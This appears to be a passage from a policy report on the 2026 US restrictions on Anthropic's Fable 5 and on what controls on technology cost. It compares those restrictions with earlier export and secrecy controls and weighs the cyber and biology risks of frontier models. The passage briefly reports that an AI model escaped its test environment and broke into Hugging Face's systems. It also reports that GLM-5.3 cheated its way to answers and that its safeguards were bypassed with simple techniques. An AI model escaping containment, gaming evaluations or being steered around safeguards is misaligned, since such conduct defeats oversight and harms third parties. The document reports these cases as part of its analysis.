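Firms may also have held back from Fable 5 after it returned. In its first month back, it accounted for only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent there. Fear of another shutdown could explain this, but Ramp attributes it to the price, which was about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's share of tokens supports Ramp's explanation, because the government had restricted Sol too and it still made up 25% of the OpenAI tokens bought. Firms also had less reason to pay for Fable 5 if,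 as Hua found, most work went about as well without it.

### What developers stand to lose

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, argues that restrictions threaten investment in frontier models. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he says a developer earns back much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay shortens the time it has to do so. He adds that companies are building data centres for a worldwide market, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred approved companies.

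Revenue data give the first claim some support. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% to more than $40 billion in the quarter when GPT-5.6 went on general sale, according to a report that Willison quoted. If the new models caused the whole rise, they brought in about $200 million a week, though demand for AI was growing anyway. Prices also fall quickly. The average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell 41% in about six months, from its March peak to $0.68, partly because they chose cheaper models.

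In July, Opus 4.8, which the government had not restricted, took 28% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic models. That was more than twice the share of Fable 5, which was released less than two weeks after it. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter. If Fable 5 would have earned 11.4% of revenue at that rate during the 19 days it was unavailable, Anthropic lost about $400 million, or 2% of a quarter's revenue. The loss is smaller after counting what customers spent on Opus 4.8 instead.

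Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share prospectus. Fortune reports quarter-over-quarter growth of 47%, down from 144%. But the shutdown fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when growth was faster. Kharazian's explanation, that businesses had reached the limit of what they would spend, fits the timing better.

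A longer delay could matter more, because margins may be thin. Menlo Ventures estimates that each dollar spent on developing models brings in $1.70 of revenue, and developers must also pay to run the models out of that revenue. Suppose a model costs 100 to train, earns 170 and costs 50 to run, leaving a profit of 20. If it earns 20 a month after running costs in its first three months, losing one of those months wipes out the profit. This assumes that rivals keep selling during the delay. If a review holds back every developer's new model for a month, each still gets its period at the top, but a month later, and developers lose sales mainly to foreign competitors outside the review. A rule that treats developers alike may therefore hurt them less than one that singles out a company, even though it leaves users with fewer good substitutes.

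Investors have not behaved as if Ball's second fear had come true. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the largest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at about $725 billion for 2026, with total capital spending projected to pass $1 trillion in 2027. Anthropic's October filing showed roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing capacity. Contracts like these take years to negotiate and fulfil, so some of the spending may reflect decisions made before June. Permanently limiting sales to a short list of buyers would also test investors much more than a shutdown that ended in under three weeks.

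Revenue is also more concentrated than Ball's picture of a global market suggests. Kharazian found that 1% of the businesses on Ramp provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn there, and that most of these businesses are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. Vetting a few hundred American firms could therefore preserve much of this revenue. However, some of the biggest buyers resell what they buy. Cursor, a coding tool, uses Claude models to serve its own customers, and a rule against foreign users would still apply to its foreign customers if Cursor passed the vetting.

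FutureSearch's forecasts for Anthropic changed mainly at the pessimistic end. Its central forecast for annualised revenue in May 2027 was $93 billion both before and after the ban. Its low-end estimate of the company's value about 90 days after the shares began trading fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the controls ended. These are one firm's estimates, not market prices. The share sale went ahead on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government could impose similar controls again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but companies tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus.

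Developers might also respond by releasing less. Days after the order, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available in July and has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Could restrictions encourage investment?

A restriction might reduce uncertainty if customers can read the rule in advance. Suppose every new model arrives three months late but nobody ever withdraws one. If the earlier project that gains 6 still ends on the same date, the firm loses a quarter of one year's payoff and gains 5.0, compared with 1.8 under the 20% risk. If the firm can use a next-best model in the meantime, it gains 5.75. Firms should prefer the predictable delay in both cases, though by much less when they have a good substitute.

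Graylin and Rosenwasser think the United States needs more rules of this kind at home and fewer export controls. They point out that China requires a security assessment before any public release, and that more than 700 generative models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. This is good evidence that review can coexist with a fast-moving industry, but much weaker evidence that review makes people trust or adopt AI, since Chinese firms might have adopted it just as quickly without the filings.

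The June directive had few of the features that could make a rule reassuring, since customers got neither notice nor published criteria. Some of the damage blamed on restriction may have come from the improvised way it was imposed.

A serious incident could deter more investment than the restrictions discussed here. If criminals used a frontier model to shut down hospitals or a payment system, governments might switch off every comparable model at once, including the next-best one that businesses would otherwise fall back on. The usual precedent is nuclear power after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, though rising costs had already been reducing American reactor orders for several years.

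In the worked example, a 5% yearly chance of losing all models, starting in year two, lowers the expected gain to about 4.8. That is slightly worse than a 20% chance of losing only the best model when the next-best keeps three-quarters of the payoff. A firm deciding whether to invest could therefore welcome a restriction that puts its best model at some risk, if the restriction makes losing all models much less likely.

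## What did earlier controls on useful technology cost and achieve?

The controls on Fable 5 ended after 18 days, too soon for any slow damage to appear. Governments have restricted other useful technologies for years or decades, long enough for economists to study the results. Those controls often kept the technology from their targets, at least for a while. They also harmed others, such as small inventors, American software users and companies whose customers were not blacklisted. They worked best on things that are hard to make and easy to count, which is only partly true of AI models.

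### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm national defence. An inventor who received a secrecy order could not disclose the invention or appeal, and from 1941 risked two years in prison for breaking the order. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, on roughly one in 25 patent applications. They covered radar and cryptography, but also synthetic rubber and fuel production. The office cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

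Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that firms that had many of their wartime patent applications made secret were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields than firms that had few. The difference lasted until at least 1960 and came mainly from small firms and firms without government research contracts. Patent records cannot show whether these firms invented less or just stopped applying for patents. Gross leans towards thinking they invented less, because large firms would have been more likely to switch to trade secrets, and they reacted less.

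To measure how secrecy affected later inventions, Gross used the fact that all the orders ended together. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from June 1945 for only a few months. He compared how often later patents cited secret patents and others from the same field and year. Among firms without government contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940. The gap appeared in patents filed three to four years later and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-on work but did not permanently prevent it.

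Gross found no such effect for government contractors, who could ask permission to share a secret invention with suppliers. This is mild evidence that giving vetted partners access reduces the damage. But contractors also had a guaranteed customer, so sharing may not explain the difference.

Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

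The secrecy orders seem to have achieved their purpose. Words that first appeared in secret patents suddenly became more common in books and other patents in 1945, so secrecy had probably kept the ideas out of print. This evidence does not show what spies learned. Gross excluded the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed sealed after the war, and Soviet agents had already obtained many of that project's secrets.

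The costs of the secrecy orders apply only partly to AI. Other inventors can learn how something works from its patent, but a company that sells access to a hosted model does not reveal how it built the model. Withholding the model therefore deprives people of a tool more than of knowledge. The secrecy orders also lasted much longer, adding about two and a half years to the wait for a patent on applications from 1940 and 1941.

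The secrecy orders were easier to impose than to lift. Any one of four agencies could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office lifted the order early, which took two to six months. One official described a "natural tendency" to play it safe and leave orders in place. When Congress wrote a peacetime version in 1951, it limited each order to a year unless an agency renewed it, and gave inventors a right of appeal. An AI restriction without an end date could persist in the same way, because an official who lifts it too early may be blamed for an attack, while nobody can identify the inventions prevented by lifting it too late.

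### Weak encryption for export

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it. Mass-market software was easier to export if its keys were only 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found such a key in eight days with one $83,000 computer, which could have tried every possible key in 15 days. At the same speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,750 years.

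The fullest assessment from the time is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world. American companies dominated the software market, and few foreign ones sold general-purpose programs with encryption built in. Critics pointed to a survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, that found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, but many of these were separate tools that most people would not bother to install.

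Export controls on encryption did little against the most serious targets, because major powers made their own ciphers. It is hard to say how much the controls slowed everyone else, because few people used encryption even in the United States, where anyone could buy it.

American users still ended up with weaker products. Software companies made about half their sales abroad, and supporting one version for all customers was cheaper than supporting two. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in American shops, but most Americans used the downloadable version, which had weak encryption because foreigners could download it too. Microsoft likewise shipped a version of Windows NT with 40-bit encryption worldwide, and American buyers who wanted stronger encryption had to replace the encryption module themselves. In June 2026, Americans similarly lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic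 could not separate them from foreigners.

The licensing process added uncertainty. Officials could refuse a licence for classified reasons without explaining them, and one company was still waiting after more than a year for permission to use its own software with its foreign offices. Small firms without lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out. The National Research Council's report also bears on today's classified tests of AI models, because 13 of the committee's 16 members had security clearances and concluded that the public could debate encryption policy properly without the classified details.

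### Who estimated the losses?

Industry groups produced most of the figures for what encryption controls cost.

| Source | What it measured | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey cited by the Software Publishers Association | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Company revenue "at risk" | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Possible lost sales of encryption products in 2000 | $3–6 billion |
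| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Possible lost sales of related computer systems in 2000 | $30–60 billion |

The largest figure is 375 times the smallest. All three groups spoke for companies that the rules affected, but their figures differ mainly because they counted different things. Suppose a foreign hospital rejects a $1 million computer system because its encryption is weak. The loss could be $1 million, or only the few thousand dollars that the encryption was worth. If the hospital never asked an American company for a quote, the loss would not appear in any survey. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It considered even the lowest estimates, a few hundred million dollars a year, "not a trivial sum", though not enough to settle the argument.

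ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, estimated that controls on emerging technologies could cost American companies $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in exports over five years. It got this range by assuming that exports would fall by 5%, 10% or 20%, so the range doesn't show which fall is likely. Predictions of what AI restrictions will cost should be checked for similar assumptions.

### Security flaws that outlived the rules

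The United States and the European Union relaxed most encryption controls around 2000, according to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019). But browsers and web servers still supported the weak ciphers designed for export. In an attack called FREAK, someone who can intercept a browser's connection to a website changes the browser's opening message to request one of these ciphers, and can then break the weak key. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable when researchers disclosed the attack in March 2015, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015).

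Researchers had found two more attacks on export-grade encryption by March 2016. Mobile phones had a similar problem with A5/2, a cipher deliberately weakened for export. *On Security Research Towards Future Mobile Network Generations* (2017) recounts that researchers broke it almost in real time. Old settings are slow to disappear because removing them might cut off older devices. In *Mind the Gap*, Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned a million internet domains and found that many sites with the newest encryption still kept outdated options.

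Nobody seems to have worked out what these flaws cost, and no estimate from the 1990s included them. A weakened AI model is less likely to leave lasting flaws like these if the developer hosts it, because the developer can replace it for everyone at once. Open-weight models are more like the export ciphers, since old copies stay in use and nobody can force their owners to update them.

### Satellites

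American satellite makers faced stricter export rules after a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed in 1996. Engineers from American companies helped analyse the failure, and US officials feared their advice would also improve Chinese missiles. Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the munitions list, effective March 1999. Companies then needed State Department approval to sell satellites to foreign customers, in Canada as well as China, or even to discuss many technical details with them.

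Industry groups say that the American share of world satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. The Aerospace Industries Association estimated in *Competing for Space* (2012) that American manufacturers lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. In a government survey published in 2007, companies estimated that the controls cost them about $600 million a year in foreign sales.

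The fall in market share is a poor measure of the rules' effect. The comparison starts four years before they took effect, and customers order so few large satellites that a handful of contracts can change the share a lot. Demand also collapsed after the telecoms boom, a weak euro made European satellites cheaper, and European manufacturers were already improving. If, for example, the American share of a $5 billion annual world market fell from 60% to 40%, American companies would lose $1 billion a year in sales. If half of that drop would have happened without the rules, the rules would account for only $500 million of the annual loss.

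There is better evidence that the rules helped foreign competitors. The French company Alcatel began building satellites without American parts and advertised them as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the American regulations. China launched several on its own rockets. The rules kept American engineers away from Chinese launches, as Congress wanted, but Chinese customers could still buy Western satellites.

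In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that removing most communications satellites from the munitions list would not harm national security. The government took them off the list in 2014 but kept the ban on exports to China. This suggests much of the cost had come from restricting sales to friendly countries, which added little security. The June directive on Claude models was similarly broad, covering Canadians as well as Chinese users.

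### Cutting off Chinese customers

More recent controls name particular customers. The Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence, and it usually refuses licences for those on its main list. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined what happened to American suppliers when their Chinese customers were added to these lists.

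The estimate comes from comparing each supplier's share price with the price predicted by its usual relationship to the market. If a share that normally moves in line with the market falls 1.5% while the market rises 1%, the abnormal fall is 2.5%. The average abnormal fall in the weeks around an announcement was also 2.5%, which came to $857 million in market value per supplier, or about $130 billion for all 156.

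The earlier version of the study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), gives more detail on how the suppliers' business changed over the next three years. It compares the suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had no customers on the lists.

| Outcome for suppliers | Change after a customer was listed |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
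| Number of employees | −7.1% |
| Investment in buildings and equipment | No robust change |
| Ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers | 50–75% more |
| New relationships with Chinese customers | 60–68% fewer |
| Number of American customers | No significant change |

The suppliers therefore gave up more Chinese business than the rules required, probably because they feared that an unlisted customer would pass their products on. Within three years, they had not replaced those customers with new ones at home or in allied countries.

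The $130 billion is a loss to shareholders, not to the whole American economy. Some of it may reflect investors' fear of further controls, and some of the lost profit may have gone to other American companies. The study does not measure the security benefits. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* analyzed 30 leading chip companies and found no substantial evidence so far that recent controls had harmed innovation. That fits the New York Fed finding that suppliers cut jobs but not investment.

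*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also finds harm beyond the banned sales. After the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014, affected American companies exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries and had lower average payrolls. The share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

Chinese companies on the lists replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. Revenue also rose at the non-American companies that already supplied them. For several years, Chinese chipmakers bought advanced equipment from the Dutch company ASML, until the Netherlands restricted those exports under American pressure.

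In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a 2007 American rule restricting exports of goods that the Chinese military might use. The government planned to control 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5%, and imports from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other countries replaced only part of the lost trade. But the affected companies raised their research spending by 49.1% and filed 41.3% more patents. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the controlled products.

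Patents are an imperfect measure of technical ability, and some of this research may have gone into reinventing what the companies could once have bought. The dropped products were also less important to the military or easier to buy elsewhere, so the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest that a control can deny a country a product while encouraging it to develop its own.

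CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead*, a reply to one of the New York Fed researchers, argues that lost profits matter less than American companies' position relative to their rivals. On this view, the greater danger is that foreign companies will undercut the controls and help China catch up. The ASML case supports both sides, because it shows that one country's controls leak and that pressure on allies can eventually stop the leaks.

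AI developers should find replacement customers more easily than these suppliers did. A machine built for a Chinese chip factory may have few other buyers, but a developer short of computing capacity can give the freed capacity to the next customer in line. The tendency to overreact is more relevant to AI, since a cloud company that cannot tell which clients have ties to a listed organisation might drop many innocent ones.

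### Nuclear materials

Controls on nuclear materials are the usual example of success. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine are now known or believed to have them. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb needs, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to around 90%, which takes expensive, specialised equipment. Countries can therefore control both the material and the equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN body, keeps count of nuclear material in most countries and treats any quantity of plutonium above 8 kilograms as significant. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to restrict sales of sensitive equipment.

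The controls hinder relatively little useful work because few organisations need weapons-grade material. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to only 3–5%. Low enrichment is an imperfect safeguard, because making reactor fuel already involves most of the work needed to enrich uranium to weapons grade. This is one reason inspectors keep counting the fuel after delivery.

Even nuclear controls leaked. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India went without most foreign nuclear fuel and technology for its civilian reactors until 2008, but still tested more weapons in 1998. The physicist R. Scott Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that many countries could build centrifuges without foreign help, so export controls explain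 less of why few countries have the bomb than people think. Alliances, treaties and threats of sanctions have also discouraged countries from building one, so nobody can say with confidence how many the controls themselves stopped.

### Which conditions do AI models meet?

Nuclear materials were easier to control than encryption because they are scarce physical things with few legitimate users and few substitutes. The National Research Council pointed out that anyone can copy software perfectly at almost no cost, send it over a telephone line, or carry the underlying ideas abroad in their head. Where AI models fall between the two depends on who holds the weights.

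| | Nuclear materials | Encryption software in the 1990s | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can somebody withhold it? | Yes, it is scarce and inspectors can count it | Hardly, since anyone can copy it | Yes, unless somebody steals the weights | Not after release |
| How many people have a legitimate use for it? | Very few | Almost everyone | Almost everyone | Almost everyone |
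| Does a safer version meet their needs? | Mostly, as reactor fuel | No, weak encryption protects badly | For most users, but not for many biologists or security teams | Only until somebody removes the safeguards |
| Can targets get it elsewhere? | With difficulty | Yes, though often in a less convenient form | Often, from rivals or open-weight models | Yes, from any copy |

A hosted model is easier to withhold than encryption software or a satellite design because the developer can refuse requests on its own servers. Training one also takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Officials can count these chips, so the production of frontier models resembles uranium enrichment more than the use of those models does.

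But restricting the use of an AI model affects far more people than restricting plutonium, and it does not protect anyone from an equally strong rival model. CNAS (2020), another Washington think tank, warned that opportunities for effective export controls were becoming rarer as technical knowledge spread to more countries.

The table also suggests that restricting a few dangerous functions burdens legitimate users less than restricting a whole model. An accountant using Fable 5 with its hacking safeguards on, like a power company using reactor fuel, doesn't need what has been withheld. A security researcher whose legitimate requests go to an older model is more like the foreign customer who got 40-bit encryption in 1995, because the safer version fails at the job she needs it for. Unless she can get vetted access, she bears much of the burden of the restriction.

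## What harm does holding a model back prevent, and for how long?

The restrictions of 2026 probably kept the strongest hacking abilities away from most attackers for five to seven months, until Chinese developers published models of similar strength that anyone could download. How much harm this prevented is less clear. The best models can carry out simulated attacks that would take a skilled person days, but there is little public evidence of real ones. In biology, the best experiment found no significant benefit to novices from 2025 models.

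A restriction prevents only the harm that attackers could not do with their next-best model. Suppose a criminal group breaks into 10 companies a month with the tools it has and would break into 14 with the withheld model. Withholding the model for five months prevents 20 break-ins, although the group still commits 50. If an equally good model becomes available after two months, the restriction prevents only eight.

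### Releases that nobody can undo

The case for restriction rests partly on the fact that some mistakes are permanent. A developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can never get them back, whereas withholding a harmless model for three months delays its users by three months. Z.ai, a Chinese laboratory that publishes its own models' weights, helped write *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which calls such releases "one-directional".

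Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

A hosted model is easier to take back, as Anthropic showed in June when it switched off Fable 5. But attackers keep what they already got from the model, such as a working exploit or a stolen database. This is the argument for being careful before a public launch, even when the developer keeps the weights.

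Withholding a model also gives defenders time to fix software flaws before attackers get comparable models. The delay helps less in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. But a pandemic could kill far more people than any software flaw is likely to, so even a small reduction in its probability could be worth a lot.

### What models add to a hacker's abilities

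AISI uses two main kinds of test. A "capture the flag" exercise tests one skill at a time by having the model break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A "cyber range" is a simulated network in which the model must link many steps into one attack. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a cyber range called The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps in the range, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities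 advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems that the first version had failed to finish.

These ranges are easier than most real targets. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations once it was inside their networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A small hospital with old software and one IT employee is probably at greater risk from the model than a large bank.

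Models also make it riskier to install updates late. When a company publishes a security fix, an attacker can study the change to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't updated. This used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and it built working exploits from eight. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. When Anthropic turned off the safeguards on its public models, they also built exploits, but fewer. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore denied attackers a real advantage, though a smaller one than if they had no other AI to use.

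### Attacks outside the laboratory

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, lists several real cases of attackers using AI. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely. The attackers used Claude, a hosted model, so Anthropic could detect them and close their accounts. By mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in one Asian country.

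In July an AI model escaped from its test environment, found previously unknown flaws and broke into the systems of a third party, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. This case provides little evidence about access restrictions, because the model escaped during a test, before the question of who should be allowed to use it arose.

There is more evidence that criminals are interested in hacking with AI than that they succeed at it. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help them. Forum posts don't show how many of these hackers went on to break into anything, or whether they could have done it without AI.

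The PHP flaws of October 2026 are also ambiguous. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of widespread attacks.

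An attacker with the same models might have found the PHP flaws first. But the researchers who did find them also depended on access to strong models, so the case does not clearly favour restriction. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, discusses a wider run of critical flaws that month, which some people called "Black October". He thinks overworked emergency responders may be a sign that the system is working. A surge in reported flaws shows that people are finding more, but it doesn't show how many flaws criminals would have found and kept secret.

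### Biology

The best evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The researchers gave 153 novices a core set of laboratory tasks and allowed some to use AI models from mid-2025 and others only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the whole set, compared with five of the 76 without it.

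So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of the individual tasks, they estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The uncertainty ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. The result is reassuring about novices using 2025 models, but it is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who would find it easier to put a model's advice into practice.

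Models have also improved since then. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Developers use these thresholds to decide when to add precautions. Unlike a trial, the thresholds don't measure how much more a malicious person could achieve with the model.

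Restricting a model now cannot withhold the kind of help that the trial tested, because open-weight models have caught up with the models of mid-2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, had similar overall abilities to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Anthropic's limits on biology in Fable 5 can therefore prevent only the additional harm that newer models make possible.

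### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index, 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. But Fable 5 already scored 60 on the same index. Open-weight developers took 3.4 months to match the score of 51, and they might need more or less time to get from there to 60.

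Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in overall ability vary widely. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, averaged the gap on Epoch AI's general index, while CAISI (2026) ran its own tests on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. For hacking, Lee and Barry (2026) examined GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. Most recently, AISI tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

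| Source and month in 2026 | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | Best models since January | Overall | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
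| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 5 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure may be more accurate. The security firm Irregular found a related problem in GLM-5.3, which succeeded at multistage attacks but also broke instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model reached some answers by cheating.

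The scores are also uncertain. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 152, with an interval from 148 to 159. That interval includes the scores of both OpenAI's GPT-5 (150), released in August 2025, and its GPT-5.5 (158), released three days after Kimi K2.6. On this score alone, Kimi K2.6 could have been eight months behind OpenAI or level with it. Averaging over several models, as Edwards and Emberson did, reduces this uncertainty.

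AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in the hacking ability of open-weight models released during most of 2025. The gap had narrowed by July 2026 and has "broadly held" since. Attackers' tools are improving even with a constant lag, because the open-weight models of late 2026 are much better at hacking than those of 2025.

In July it was unclear whether open-weight developers would quickly match Mythos Preview's jump. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved building browser exploits, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. The best American models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

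Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro three months later and published its weights in November. It performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new AISI ranges with stronger defences, although neither model finished the hardest range. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If so, the model still had a great deal of hacking skill.

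### Who can use a downloaded model?

The lag matters less if attackers cannot run these models. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Z.ai has an interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible when attackers want to retrain a model or run it on their own machines.

Renting access to a hosted model is cheaper than running it on private machines. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But the hosting company can monitor its customers, so a cautious criminal may prefer to pay for private machines. Smaller models also become good enough over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer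 hardware match the frontier within about a year.

Attackers can already use GLM-5.3 to write working exploits. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used it to turn Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mythos Preview had shown a similar ability in the spring. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Anthropic's researchers still bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same techniques did not work on the guarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI and CAISI also found that the safeguards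 on recent Chinese open-weight models did little to stop hacking tasks.

### Copying, theft and rival models

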